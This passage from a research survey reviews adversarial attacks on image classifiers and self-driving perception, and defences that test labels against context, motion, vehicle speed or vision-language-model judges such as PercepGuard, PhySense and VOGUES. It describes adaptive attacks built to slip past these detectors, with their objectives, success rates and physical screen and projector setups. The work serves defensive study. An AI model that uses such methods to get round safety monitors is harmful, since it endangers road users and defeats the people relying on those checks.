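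An attacker who removes the label "bicycle" while trying to keep the other labels fixed is easier to catch, because "vehicle" remains. An attack that ignores the other labels is harder to catch because related labels often change together. *Multi-concept adversarial attacks* (2021) describes a similar side effect, in which noise aimed at one classifier also affects classifiers for other concepts, even unrelated ones.

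The test is lenient in that it counts each label only as present or absent, whereas the penalty that Melacci and colleagues use depends on the scores. With a cut-off of 0.5, scores of 0.9 for "cat" and 0.55 for "animal" count as consistent, but the penalty is 0.9 × 0.45 = 0.405, which could be enough to trigger an alarm. GMLA might therefore do worse against a check on scores, though an attacker could add the penalty to the attack's objective.

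GMLA can also change labels that the graph doesn't connect to the target. In a test on OpenImages, a dataset with 9,600 labels, attacks on one label changed about 0.3% of the unrelated labels, or roughly 30 per image. A written hierarchy accepts a stray "sofa" label on a street scene as long as the "furniture" label is also present. A check that learns which objects appear together, such as SCENE-BERT, might flag it. Combining the two kinds of check could make the attack harder, but Mahmood and Elhamifar did not test this.

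A universal perturbation works on many different images, so an attacker can compute it in advance. Preparing one for every combination of labels is impractical, since even 35 labels have more than 34 billion combinations. In *Compositional Targeted Multi-Label Universal Perturbations* (2025), Mahmood and Elhamifar learn perturbations for individual labels and combine them as needed, so the computation grows in proportion to the number of labels. An attacker could in principle use these perturbations to make a consistent set of label changes without running a new optimisation for each image.

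### What a proof can guarantee

All these results depend on which attacks researchers tried. A certificate proves mathematically that no perturbation within a given budget can succeed, even one that nobody has thought of. Written rules suit such proofs because the rules' effect on the output is explicit.

In the motorbike example, a defender might be able to prove that no perturbation within the budget raises the "animal" score above 0.35. An attacker who wants the label "cat" needs a cat score above 0.5, so the penalty for breaking the rule "cat is an animal" must exceed 0.5 × 0.65 = 0.325. A check that rejects images with a penalty above 0.3 would catch every such attack. If the proven limit for "animal" were 0.95, the penalty could be as low as 0.025, and a threshold low enough to catch every attack would also reject many clean images.

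The rule can therefore extend robustness from one label to another, but the defender first needs a robust "animal" score. This is consistent with Tramèr's theorem that a secure check is nearly as hard to build as a robust classifier. The rule can still be useful, because a broad distinction, such as animal versus vehicle, may be easier to make robust than a choice among a hundred species.

Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *End-to-end Robustness for Sensing-Reasoning Machine Learning Pipelines*, develop the general version of this argument. Their system has several "sensors", which are networks that each score one label, and a reasoning component that combines the scores using weighted rules. Existing methods for single networks prove that a perturbation of limited size moves each sensor's score by at most some amount. Yang and colleagues then calculate how far the final probability *R*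 can move when every score moves within its own limit. The result is a statement of the form

$$\|\eta\|\le C_I\;\Rightarrow\;|R(x+\eta)-R(x)|\le C_E$$

where η is the perturbation, *C<sub>I</sub>* is the budget and *C<sub>E</sub>* is the largest possible change in the final probability. If the clean probability of "cat" is 0.1 and *C<sub>E</sub>* is 0.3, no attack within the budget can raise it above 0.4.

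The calculation can require a great deal of computing. Yang and colleagues prove that for general sets of rules it is at least as hard as adding up the weights of all possible combinations of labels. With 30 yes-or-no labels, there are about a billion combinations. They give workable methods for certain kinds of reasoning component, assuming the defender can already compute the probabilities for clean inputs.

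On images of primates, with rules from the species' family tree, they report certified robustness above 50% when an attacker perturbs half of the sensors with a total (Euclidean) budget of 0.5. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the image is 224 pixels square, spreading this budget evenly changes each value by only about a third of one level out of 255. An attack that uses ADC's full budget of 10 on every pixel is about 30 times larger.

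The limit on how many sensors the attacker can reach is also a strong assumption. If all the sensors use the same photograph, one perturbation reaches all of them. The limit is more realistic when the sensors have separate inputs, such as images from different cameras. In another test, on stock market news, Yang and colleagues let the attacker affect every sensor and report certified robustness of almost 100%, but they assume there that no sensor's confidence changes by more than 0.5, which the defender would have to prove separately.

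Later methods are meant to reduce the computation needed for reasoning or make the guarantee more useful. *CARE* (2022) approximates exact reasoning with a graph network, so it can handle larger image datasets. In one test, the system reads words from a known list, and the rules specify which letter belongs in each position. The method achieves higher certified robustness than earlier defences that don't use such rules.

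*COLEP* (2024) gives a guarantee about a set of labels instead of a single one. It builds on conformal prediction, which uses labelled examples to choose sets that contain the true label with a chosen probability, such as 90%. COLEP applies the rules through probabilistic circuits, which are models designed to make exact probability calculations manageable. It then calculates upper and lower limits on each label's probability under any perturbation up to a given size, and uses these limits to construct a certified set.

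For an attacked stop sign, the certified set might contain both "stop sign" and "speed limit". A car could respond cautiously, but the set doesn't identify the sign or show that anyone has tampered with it. Conformal guarantees also normally hold on average over images like the labelled examples, so sets with a 90% guarantee could include the correct label much less often on rare scenes. If the perturbation is larger than the proof covers, the guarantee no longer applies.

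## PercepGuard: checking a label against motion and vehicle speed

*That Person Moves Like A Car* (Man, Muller and colleagues, 2023) introduced PercepGuard, which uses a neural network to check whether an object's movement fits its label. A car's motion varies too much for an exact rule like "a stop sign is an octagon", so the network learns the usual patterns from driving videos. PercepGuard works even for a lone car on an empty road, where SCENE-BERT would have nothing to compare it with, and it can use data from sensors other than the camera.

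### From a track to a second label

Self-driving systems usually follow each detected object from frame to frame. This produces a track, a sequence of boxes around the same object. PercepGuard describes each box by the two coordinates of its centre, its height and its width, and feeds these four numbers into a recurrent network one frame at a time. The network keeps a summary of the track so far and updates it with each new box:

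$$g_i=R_\theta(b_i,\,g_{i-1})$$

Here *b<sub>i</sub>* is the box in frame *i*, *g<sub>i</sub>* is the summary after that frame, and θ stands for the learned parameters. A final layer turns the summary into a probability for each class. If the most probable class differs from the detector's label, PercepGuard raises an alarm.

Because the camera moves with the vehicle, the way a bounding box moves across the picture helps indicate what the object is. A car ahead tends to stay near the centre, while a pedestrian on the pavement drifts towards the edge as the camera approaches. The box's shape also helps, since people's boxes are narrower than cars'.

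The network's accuracy levels off after four or five frames. Man and colleagues' videos have five frames per second, so the network needed about a second of driving to reach that accuracy. A car at 60 mph covers 27 metres in a second. The paper equates five frames with 0.17 seconds, but that assumes video at 30 frames per second.

### A car that the detector labels as a person

Suppose a self-driving car is following another car at 30 mph. A screen on the back of the car in front shows a pattern that makes the detector report a person, so the self-driving car may brake hard in moving traffic. The table shows how PercepGuard should respond to five versions of this scene.

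| Scene | Detector's label | Box | Own speed | Class that fits the track | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | Car | Wide, stays central | Not used | Car | No |
| Attacker ignores PercepGuard | Person | Wide, stays central | Not used | Car | Yes |
| Attacker also narrows the box | Person | Narrow, stays central | Not used | Person | No |
| Same attack, with speed included | Person | Narrow, stays central | 30 mph | Car | Yes |
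| Same attack in a traffic queue | Person | Narrow, stays central | 2 mph | Person | No |

Narrowing the box works when PercepGuard has only the boxes, because they show motion relative to the camera. A narrow box that stays in the centre could be a person standing in front of a stationary car. The vehicle's own speed rules this out:

$$v_{\text{object}}=v_{\text{own}}+v_{\text{relative}}$$

An object that stays the same distance ahead of a car travelling at 30 mph is also moving at 30 mph, which is faster than anyone can run, so the label "person" is implausible. If the car is travelling at 2 mph, the object is moving at walking pace and "person" is plausible. PercepGuard gives its network the car's speed along with the four numbers for each box, and the network learns how they are related instead of applying a written rule.

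### An attacker who knows the check

Man and colleagues assume an attacker who knows every parameter of the detector and of PercepGuard but can change only the physical scene, for instance with a sticker, a screen or a projector. They exclude attackers who can edit the video digitally, since anyone with that access could probably change the system's decisions directly. They set no perturbation budget, because nobody inspects the video, but the attacker keeps the pattern as weak as possible.

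The adaptive attack searches for a pattern Δ that solves

$$\min_{\Delta}\;\|\Delta\|+100\,L_{\text{label}}+100\,L_{\text{track}}$$

*L*<sub>label</sub> measures how far the detector is from reporting a person in the least successful frame. *L*<sub>track</sub> measures how far the recurrent network is from classifying the resulting boxes as a person. An attacker who ignores PercepGuard leaves out the last term. This attack uses the same idea as ADC but optimises everything at once instead of in stages.

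The first test used BDD100K, a set of real driving videos from the United States, and gave PercepGuard only the bounding boxes. The attacker tried to get cars labelled as people by placing a square patch on an image 416 pixels wide. A patch 60 pixels wide covers the whole back of most cars in these videos. The results are percentages.

| Patch width | Ignores PercepGuard: fools detector | PercepGuard detects | Joint success | Adaptive: fools detector | PercepGuard detects | Joint success |
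|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 pixels | 83.5 | 99.6 | 0.3 | 73.3 | 98.7 | 0.9 |
| 40 pixels | 89.4 | 100 | 0 | 80.5 | 90.3 | 7.8 |
| 60 pixels | 92.9 | 100 | 0 | 87.6 | 85.7 | 12.6 |

Even without vehicle speed, PercepGuard stops a far larger share of adaptive attacks than SCEME did. ADC's joint success rate against SCEME was between 57% and 86% when it could alter the whole image, while the largest patch tested against PercepGuard reached 12.6%.

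Much of the difference may come from the small area the attacker could change. Man and colleagues also simulated a powerful projector that could alter more than half of the picture, everything except the sky. PercepGuard detected only 42% of adaptive attacks in this setting. The paper reports a joint success rate of 62.7%, but its formula gives about 51%. With more area to change, the attacker can shift and reshape the boxes as well as change the label.

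The boxes usually have to change a lot before the class changes. In a separate test, Man and colleagues altered the boxes directly, without making an image that would produce the altered boxes. In 87% of 181 tracks, the class changed only once the overlap between the old and new boxes had fallen to 50% or less.

### Adding the vehicle's speed

Man and colleagues ran the speed tests in Carla, a driving simulator, instead of on BDD100K. Carla provided the vehicle's own velocity, which a wheel sensor would measure on a real car, and each object's relative velocity, which a laser scanner (LiDAR) or radar would measure. The attacker again used 60-pixel patches and had full knowledge of the check.

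| Sensors the attacker controls | Fools detector | PercepGuard detects | Joint success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 88.8% | 99.4% | 0.6% |
| Camera and LiDAR | 89.9% | 97.9% | 1.9% |
| Camera and speed sensor | 90.5% | 85.3% | 13.3% |
| All three | 90.9% | 72.7% | 24.8% |

Man and colleagues report 86% detection without vehicle speed, on real videos with five classes of object, and 99% with it, on videos simulated in Carla with three classes. They attribute the increase to speed, but they report no attack in Carla without the speeds, so some of the improvement may come from the change of dataset. The false positive rate also rose, from 5% of clean tracks on BDD100K to 8% in Carla.

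The comparisons within Carla are better evidence. Detection falls by 14 points when the attacker also controls the speed sensor, so the network must be relying on that sensor. The LiDAR matters much less, although it supplies as many numbers, because the change in a box's size already shows whether an object is getting closer.

Speed also seems to help against wide-projector attacks. PercepGuard detected 97% of them in Carla, compared with 42% on BDD100K, and the change of dataset alone seems unlikely to explain the gap.

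### Why a second sensor costs more to fool

ADC could evade SCEME with a single perturbation because the detector and SCEME use the same pixels. A patch on a car can't change what a wheel sensor measures, so the attacker needs a second attack, with different equipment, to falsify the speed. Man and colleagues note that the known attack on wheel sensors works only within a few centimetres of the vehicle, and the false speeds would also have to match the false bounding boxes from frame to frame.

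A new clue therefore helps the defense most when it is informative about the label and the attacker can't change it with the patch. Adding clues that the attacker controls can even make attacks more successful. An attacker who controlled all three sensors succeeded 25% of the time in Carla, about twice the rate of the 60-pixel patch against boxes alone on BDD100K.

An attacker can avoid much of this difficulty by waiting for slow traffic. In a queue, the speed sensor correctly reads 2 mph, which is consistent with a false "person" label. The attack probably does less harm there than on a motorway, but it could still keep a car from moving off.

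Whether PercepGuard catches an attack also depends on the label the attacker chooses. Motion can't expose a stop sign mislabeled as a speed limit sign, the attack that motivated context checks, because both signs stand still. The Carla version of PercepGuard also puts all traffic signs in one class. Man and colleagues reply that broad categories are enough for safety, which is more convincing for cars and trucks than for signs.

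Motion also constrains the label "person" more than the label "car", because a car can move at walking pace but a person can't run at 30 mph. An attack that makes a pedestrian look like a car should therefore be harder to catch than the reverse, but the main experiments tested only attacks that made cars and trucks look like people.

Sensors that send data over the same network inside the vehicle may not be independent. *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes an attacker who uses that network to delay some of the data. Delaying LiDAR data by one frame cut the average precision of car detection by up to 88.5% in systems that combine LiDAR with cameras. PercepGuard's threat model excludes this attacker.

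### False alarms and the comparison with SCEME

A false positive rate of 5% per track is high for a busy road. BDD100K's tracking videos contain about 130,000 objects in 1,600 clips of 40 seconds, or about 81 per clip. If 5% of those objects set off false alarms, a car would get one about every ten seconds. Man and colleagues recommend treating an alarm as a warning to the planning software, not as an instruction to ignore the object.

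PercepGuard's false positive rate may be higher on other data. A network trained in Carla and tested on BDD100K flagged 17% of clean tracks. Yu, Li and colleagues (2024) re-tested PercepGuard for *PhySense*, their paper on a rival defence, and found that it detected 95.9% of attacks with a false positive rate of 23.3%. It often classified pedestrians and cyclists as vehicles. Some tracks also had missing frames, which made objects appear to jump and so move too fast.

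To compare PercepGuard with SCEME, Man and colleagues switched to Faster R-CNN and made it label cars as people in each frame. SCEME checked each frame separately, and the researchers combined the results. PercepGuard detected 98% of the attacks at a false positive rate of 5%, a better trade-off than SCEME's. It also performed about equally well regardless of the number of objects in the scene, while SCEME's AUC first fell and then rose, as in the original study.

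PercepGuard also beat NIC, an older defence that checks whether the activity inside an image classifier follows its usual patterns. That comparison was less even, because NIC isn't designed for object detectors. NIC also failed to detect ordinary photographs of people placed over cars, which contain no optimised noise for it to find. None of the attacks in these comparisons was designed to evade a defence, so the results don't show which check would be hardest for an informed attacker to evade.

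Man and colleagues also trained a recurrent network on sequences of SCEME's internal signals. With the feature vector *r* alone, the network classified 97% of clean tracks correctly and detected 98% of 200 attacks. With any one of the gates, which record how the surroundings affected a region, accuracy was below 40% for four classes. This fits the suspicion that SCEME relies mainly on the features in *r*. But accuracy was also below 40% with *r* and all the gates together. Since adding the gates doesn't remove the information in *r*, the network may have failed to learn from such long inputs.

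### Screens and projectors on real roads

Man and colleagues also tried the attacks on moving vehicles. They mounted a 40-inch screen on the back of a pickup truck and taped a small projector to the dashboard of the car behind it. The screen and projector displayed either ordinary pictures of people and stop signs or optimised patches meant to make the truck look like a person. People drove both vehicles, and the researchers analysed the dashcam videos afterwards, taking the speed from the camera's GPS. An attack counted as effective if the detector gave the false label in three consecutive frames.

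| What the attacker displayed | Effective on the screen | Effective with the projector |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures of people | 63.2% | 58.8% |
| Pictures of stop signs | 40.0% | 20.0% |
| Patch that ignores PercepGuard | 52.2% | 27.3% |
| Adaptive patch | 45.5% | 20.0% |

PercepGuard detected 43 of the 45 effective attacks. The two attacks it missed showed pictures of people on the screen while the vehicles were moving at 2 mph. It caught every false stop sign, presumably because the signs moved along ahead of the camera and real stop signs are stationary.

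The test provides much less evidence about adaptive attacks. The percentages suggest that only about six of the 45 effective attacks were adaptive, since 45.5% is 5 out of 11 and 20% is 1 out of 5. These patches were also the smallest size from the simulations, where fewer than 1% of adaptive attacks succeeded. On the road they made the boxes less stable, which helped PercepGuard. The researchers drove only in a parking garage and on campus streets with limits of 25 mph or less, so they didn't test a sudden stop on a motorway, which they describe as the main danger.

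Daylight hindered the attacks more than the check did. Man and colleagues worked on the street only at night because sunlight overwhelmed both their screen and their projector. Yu and colleagues had the same problem when they recorded attacks with the cameras of a Tesla Model 3, even though their projector was rated at 4,000 lumens, compared with 300 for Man and colleagues' projector. Yu and colleagues tested screens and projectors in garages and on dark roads, and also used printed patches, which don't need to be brighter than sunlight.

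Man and colleagues estimate what a stronger projector would cost, using the relation

$$\text{lumens}\propto\text{pattern strength}\times\text{ambient light}\times\text{distance}^2$$

The researchers' 300-lumen projector could change pixel values by up to 10% of the full range at two metres at night. Evading PercepGuard typically took the full range. The researchers suggest a 9,000-lumen projector for $13,000 at night and a 75,000-lumen one for $375,000 by day. But ambient light in their example rises from 30 lux at night to 40,000 by day. At three metres, the relation between ambient light and required brightness gives about 7,000 lumens at night and 9 million by day. A projector attack in full sun is therefore probably impractical with or without PercepGuard, which itself raises the required pattern strength tenfold.

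### Attacks that leave the label alone

PercepGuard checks for a conflict between label and track, so it can miss an attack that creates no such conflict. In *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving*, Lou, Zhu and colleagues (2024) placed pieces of cardboard around a parked car, which slightly shifted the boxes that a self-driving car computed from its LiDAR. The label remained "car", but the motion-prediction software predicted that the parked car would pull out, which could make the self-driving car brake or change lanes. On a public driving dataset, the attack reached a collision rate of up to 63%. A parked car can pull out at any time, so the false track fits the label, and PercepGuard would probably raise no alarm.

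*VOGUES* (Muller, Man and colleagues, 2024), a later paper by a team that includes all of PercepGuard's designers, describes a similar gap. The team attacked the tracker, the software that links boxes between frames. One attack moved a vehicle's box 200 pixels sideways, as if the vehicle were changing lanes, and another removed all the tracks. Neither PercepGuard nor SCEME detected either attack.

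VOGUES detects parts of objects, such as wheels, heads and limbs, and matches them with the tracked boxes. If a car's box moves away but its wheels stay where they were, VOGUES raises an alarm. It uses the same camera image as the detector, so it is less independent than a speed sensor. Muller and colleagues tried to compensate by choosing networks whose weaknesses differ from the detector's and by checking that the parts move naturally over time.

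The PercepGuard paper's adaptive digital attack had no limit on the perturbation and always succeeded, but it changed pixel values by an average of 127 out of 255. The paper describes adaptive attacks as 49.9% stronger than ordinary ones. Since 127 is about 49.9% of 255, that figure seems to be the average change as a share of the full pixel range, and the real increase over an ordinary attack would be much larger.

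Even so, a better optimiser would probably find an attack with an average below the published attack's 127. An attacker with full control of the image could paint over a pedestrian with the background, which would hide the person and all their parts while leaving most pixels unchanged.

The physical results again depend on the projector. When Muller and colleagues restricted the digital attack to surfaces a projector could reach, its success rate fell by only 15%. With a small, real projector, VOGUES detected every adaptive attack that fooled the tracker. Much of the protection on the road therefore seems to come from the projector's limited brightness.

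### How later driving checks handle adaptive attacks

PhySense combines more kinds of evidence than PercepGuard. It estimates each object's size, surface texture and behaviour, and its interactions with other objects, such as a car keeping its distance from the vehicle ahead. It then chooses the labels that best fit the whole scene. Yu and colleagues report that it detected over 99% of ordinary patch attacks and usually restored the right label. Size was the most important evidence, and without it the share of correct labels fell from 98% to 70%. A patch can't change a car's actual size, but PhySense estimates size from the camera image with another neural network, which a patch might fool.

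Yu and colleagues tested PhySense against three adaptive attacks. The share of adversarial patterns that got past it even once was 12% when the attack targeted its texture and behaviour models, 7% when it targeted the final output, and zero when it targeted the memory of earlier frames. These rates are low, but the attacks used trial-and-error search because parts of PhySense provide no gradient. In 2018, Athalye and colleagues broke several defences with such parts by substituting similar functions that do have gradients. Yu and colleagues also acknowledge that the attack on the final output could do better with more computing time.

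*Physics-Aware Spatiotemporal Consistency for Transferable Defense of Autonomous Driving Perception* (2026) reports a more demanding test. Its defence predicts one class from an object's appearance and another from its motion, and uses the motion-based class if the two disagree too much. The attacker knows the parameters and can compute a gradient through the whole defence, but can't control the tracker. The strongest patches lowered the share of attacked objects that received the right label from 92.1% to 72.4%, and 16.9% of attacks went undetected. PercepGuard missed a similar share, 14%, when it used only bounding boxes against the largest patch. The datasets and patches differ, but both results suggest that checking motion from a camera can stop most patch attacks by informed attackers, even without an independent speed measurement.

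*AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) compares images from three cameras with overlapping views across two successive frames. In the Carla simulator, its detector perfectly separated clean images from three kinds of attack: blur caused by sound waves, false objects added digitally, and coloured stripes caused by electromagnetic interference. The detector had trained on examples of all three, and blur and stripes can be visible in a single frame, so the perfect score may not come from checking consistency. An older detector, CyberDet, was 98.1% accurate on the same test.

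Overlapping cameras could make an attack harder, because a false object would have to appear in the right place in every view. Sahu and colleagues didn't test this. They assume the attacker doesn't know about the detector, and they leave adaptive attacks to future work.

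## Vision-language models as judges of a scene

The checks described so far compare a detection with something fixed in advance, such as 80 object classes, a set of written rules or a few kinds of moving object. A vision-language model, trained on images together with text, does not need a predefined list or set of rules. A defender can ask it in ordinary words whether a speed limit sign belongs at a pedestrian crossing, even though COCO has no label for either.

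### Judging without a fixed list of labels

CLIP, the model that GAMA uses to plan attacks, has one encoder for images and another for text. Each turns its input into a list of numbers, and training makes the lists for a picture and its own caption point in similar directions. The similarity of an image *I* and a text *T* is

$$S(I,T)=\frac{f(I)\cdot g(T)}{\|f(I)\|\,\|g(T)\|}$$

where *f* and *g* are the two encoders. Since *g* accepts any phrase, a defender can compare a picture with "a stop sign at a junction" and "a stop sign printed on a billboard". Many newer models feed the image encoder's output into a language model, which can then answer questions about the picture.

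A co-occurrence table for the 80 COCO classes has 3,160 pairs of different classes, and each entry is a count that anyone can look up. The table doesn't record whether an object is real or only a picture, or whether one object is standing on another. A vision-language model can consider both, along with size and position. But its answers don't come from counts that the defender can look up, so the defender has to test the model to learn how often it is wrong.

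The vision-language model also has access to the pixels. Given a question about a "speed limit sign" that is really a stop sign with stickers, it might output a description of a red octagon. This would check the label against the object's appearance rather than its context, which could be more useful because it also works when the false label fits the scene.

Some systems give the judge only a text description of the scene. In *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models* (2023), an object detector describes a driving scene in words, and a language model decides whether anything in it could mislead the car. Most of the misjudgements came from the detector, which in one case described a real stop sign as a picture of one on a billboard. Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and Pese (2025) write the road type, the car's speed and the detected signs into a short record. A language model can recognise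 the mismatch in one of their examples, a stop sign on a highway with the car travelling at 65 mph. But if an attack had made the system read the stop sign as a speed limit sign, the record would look ordinary.

### Three models and three criteria

Yang and colleagues built the best-documented system for checking whether an object fits its scene. They built it to label their dataset of COCO images, each containing one generated object. They gave three large vision-language models each image and the name of its generated object. Each model checked whether the object's location and size made sense and whether the object could appear with the others in the scene. An object that failed any of these checks was classified as out of context. Yang and colleagues kept a label only if all three models agreed.

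The models agreed on 73,929 images, 76% of the total. When people checked 1,000 of these, they reached the same verdict 95.1% of the time. That is a good result, but the check left out the quarter of the images on which the models disagreed, which were probably the hardest. The models' reasons were less reliable than their verdicts. In 164 of the 1,000 images, the models agreed that the object didn't belong but disagreed about at least one criterion. The best model on these cases, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, was right in 144 of them.

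A model with 72 billion parameters is too large for many systems, so Yang and colleagues used its answers to train three models of 3 billion parameters, one for each criterion. The first two columns of the table show the percentage of generated objects on which the small models agreed with the large one. The other two show the percentage of objects in unedited COCO photographs that the small models rejected.

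| Criterion | Agreement before training | Agreement after training | False alarms before training | False alarms after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 55.4 | 65.9 | 47.4 | 16.8 |
| Location | 67.6 | 75.4 | 52.4 | 8.6 |
| Co-occurrence | 75.5 | 79.9 | 11.0 | 13.0 |

Without training, the small models rejected about half of real objects for their size or location. Training greatly reduced these errors, but a defender who raised an alarm whenever any criterion failed would still flag between 17% and 38% of real objects, depending on how much the errors on different criteria overlap. If the errors were independent, the rate would be 34%. These rates are for single objects, so an unaltered picture with many objects would rarely pass.

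The generated objects also differ from the results of an attack. A generated oven looks like an oven, so the judge only has to decide whether it belongs in the street. When an attack makes a detector label a truck "oven", the picture still shows a truck. A judge could reject that label because ovens don't belong in traffic or because the picture contains no oven, but the dataset tests only whether it can recognize objects that are out of place. If the false label were "bus", which fits the scene, the judge would have to recognize that the object isn't a bus.

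### Judging what the car does

A stop sign can mislead a car without any attacker. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) includes a real case in which an autonomous vehicle halted in flowing traffic because a truck had printed graphics that resembled stop signs. A check that only detects whether a scene is unusual can't determine whether the car handled it properly.

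*Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies* (Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues, 2026) compares the scene with the car's response. A vision-language model first receives the part of a video before the car's decisive action and chooses what a driver should do: continue, slow down, stop or wait. It then receives a description of how the car moved and applies a fixed rule about which movements match which choice. In one example, the word "STOP" appears on a billboard above a highway. The model chooses "continue", but the car brakes to a halt, so the monitor reports an anomaly.

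Older models could fail at the first step, detecting the anomaly. In *Vision Foundation Model Embedding-Based Semantic Anomaly Detection* (2025), GPT-4o classified a stop sign on a billboard as normal, with the explanation that it was an important safety reminder.

On 235 generated clips, Adejumo and colleagues' monitor detected 77% of the wrong responses and raised false alarms on 12% of the right ones. The same model judging the whole video in one step detected 54%, with false alarms on 7%. A variant that used human annotations of the decision time detected 65 of 70 unnecessary reactions but only 19 of 40 failures to react to a real hazard. The monitor is therefore weakest on the kind of error a hiding attack would cause, although none of the clips contained an attack.

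The median time for a verdict was 46.9 seconds on a powerful graphics processor. A car at 60 mph covers about 1.3 kilometres in that time, so this monitor could help people review recordings but couldn't stop a crash. *VALD* (Kadvil and Tal, 2026) saves time in a related defence by comparing a model's outputs for transformed copies of an image and calling a large model only for suspicious cases. However, the large model never checks an adversarial image that gets past the first stage.

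### How well the models connect objects with scenes

A model that judges context needs to associate objects with scenes consistently. In *Contextual Inference from Single Objects in Vision-Language Models*, Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2026) tested this with 2,392 objects from eight kinds of scene, such as kitchens and coasts. They greyed out everything except one object, then asked two models in separate questions what the object was, what kind of scene it came from, and whether the scene was indoors or outdoors.

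LLaVA 1.5 and InternVL3.5 have learned which places suit an object. Given only the object, LLaVA 1.5 named the exact scene 59% of the time and InternVL3.5 53% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Both reached about 85% when any scene in which the object sometimes appears counted as correct.

However, the scene and object that each model named did not always match. The scene was a plausible place for the object in only 62% of trials for LLaVA and 84% for InternVL. A check that raised an alarm at every mismatch would have flagged 38% of these untouched objects with LLaVA and 16% with InternVL. The false alarm rate should be lower on real photographs, because they give the models much more context, and both models named the scene correctly at least 96% of the time when they had the whole picture.

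The mismatches also suggest that the models don't infer the scene only from the name they give the object. When LLaVA misidentified the object, it still named the right scene 42% of the time. This is mildly encouraging for a defender, who could compare the two answers if an attack changed the model's name for the object but left its estimate of the scene intact, as might happen. But Vilas and colleagues studied ordinary mistakes, and an attacker can target both answers because both come from the same image.

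A strong sense of context can also make a judge too willing to confirm a plausible label. In *When Prompts Override Vision* (2026), models usually recognised that a randomly chosen object was absent from a picture, but did worse when the absent object often appears in such scenes. If an appearing attack invents a chair beside a table, a judge with this bias may agree that the chair is there. In *ORIC*, Li and colleagues found that models also make the opposite error, missing real objects that don't suit the scene.

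Vision-language models are also weak at geometry. *Multimodal Language Models Cannot Spot Spatial Inconsistencies* (2026) describes a test with two views of the same scene in which one object has the wrong pose for the camera's movement. Current models do badly on it. A defender who wanted to compare overlapping cameras would probably do better to compute the geometry explicitly than to ask a language model.

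### Detecting attacks from the response to many prompts

A vision-language model can also help detect attacks without judging the scene. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) compares each image with 70 general prompts about animals, vehicles, people, food, objects, scenes and plants. The detector uses similarity scores from the model under attack, a CLIP-style image classifier.

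The detector condenses the 70 scores into 43 features. Of these, 28 describe the seven groups of prompts, with the total positive similarity, the average, the spread and the maximum for each. Most of the others measure how smoothly the scores vary between related prompts, how far they lie from those of clean images, and how much they change when the image is slightly shifted, blurred or altered in contrast. One measure of smoothness is

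$$E=\frac12\sum_{i,j}A_{ij}(s_i-s_j)^2$$

Here *s<sub>i</sub>* is the image's similarity to prompt *i*, and *A<sub>ij</sub>* is positive only if prompts *i* and *j* have closely related meanings. *E* is large if an image matches one prompt well but that prompt's near-synonyms badly. A small network, trained on clean and attacked images, turns the 43 features into a suspicion score.

The detector tests whether the whole pattern of scores resembles the pattern for a clean image, rather than whether a ship belongs on land, so its test is much broader than scene context. It works on datasets such as CIFAR-10, whose tiny pictures mostly show one object with little around it. In a test on CIFAR-10, the features for the seven groups gave an AUC of 0.947. Adding the response to small image changes raised this to 0.978, and all 43 features together reached 0.987. The response to small image changes,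 which was the most helpful addition, works much like feature squeezing, which ignores context.

Vashagh and Razavi-Far trained the detector on one kind of attack and tested it on four others. Across three datasets and three versions of the victim model, the AUC ranged from 0.901 to 0.998. A simpler detector that uses only the victim model's confidence in its answer did far worse on STL-10 but sometimes did better on Tiny-ImageNet. For one attack on Tiny-ImageNet, the simpler detector scored 0.995, while the 43-feature detector scored 0.917 even after training on that attack.

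The full detector takes about 30 milliseconds per image, compared with 6 for the confidence score, because it processes the original and three altered copies. It could keep up with a camera at 30 frames per second, at least on the data-centre processor used in the test.

When the attacks also aimed to evade the detector, its AUC fell to between 0.769 and 0.860. On CIFAR-10 the average was 0.793, compared with about 0.99 for ordinary attacks of the same kinds. Four detectors based on distances between image features did worse in the same test. Vashagh and Razavi-Far describe the adaptive attack only briefly and don't report how often it still fooled the victim model, so a stronger attack might lower the scores further.

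*A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (Krakover, Levi and colleagues, 2026) moves even further from scene context. Its ten prompts describe tampering, such as "An image with noise", and the method needs 200 clean images but no attacked ones. It works because faint perturbations aimed at another classifier also shift CLIP's image features. One prompt separated clean and attacked images poorly, even though it meant nearly the same as two that worked well.

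*Don't Lag, RAG* (Kazoom, Lapid and colleagues, 2025) detects visible patches by retrieving similar ones from a database of known attacks and showing them to a vision-language model as examples. The best model reached 98% accuracy. Because this method checks whether part of a picture resembles an earlier attack, a new kind of patch that suits its surroundings could be harder to catch. *MAGIC* (Xing, Chung and colleagues, 2026) uses language-model agents to design patches and place them where they fit the scene, which shows that attackers can use the same knowledge of context as defenders.

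### Hiding an object without leaving a gap

Hiding attacks seldom make a list of labels implausible, but they can leave other traces in a vision-language model's output. Guesmi and Shafique (2026), in *Do Not Leave a Gap*, observe that earlier attacks suppress the model's internal features for the region around an object. The language model then often fills the gap by describing something that isn't there, which could reveal the attack, especially if the invented object doesn't suit the scene.

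The Background-Consistent Re-encoding attack makes the features of an object's region resemble those of the surrounding background and keeps the features elsewhere nearly unchanged. The model then describes an ordinary scene without the object. In the best cases, 86% of the other objects in the original caption still appeared in the new one, and the rate of invented objects was a third of the rate under attacks that suppress attention.

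The attacker needs full knowledge of the model. Guesmi and Shafique measured captions rather than the response of a context check, so the results don't give a bypass rate. They do show that a defender can't count on hidden objects to leave a gap in the description, and a judge that uses the same image features would be unlikely to flag the scene.

To identify invented objects, Guesmi and Shafique used a separate model, GLIP, to search the image for each new object in the caption. A defender could do the reverse and look for objects that GLIP finds but the caption omits. This would work only if the perturbation didn't also hide those objects from GLIP.

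### When both signals come from the same image

A consistency check can fail even when the two things it compares look quite different. In *Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword*, Trinh, Akhtar and Azam (2026) studied vision-language-action models, which control a robot from camera images and a written instruction. One such model, DeepThinkVLA, writes a short plan before it moves the arm. Trinh and colleagues tested a probe meant to detect plans that no longer fit the task or the action.

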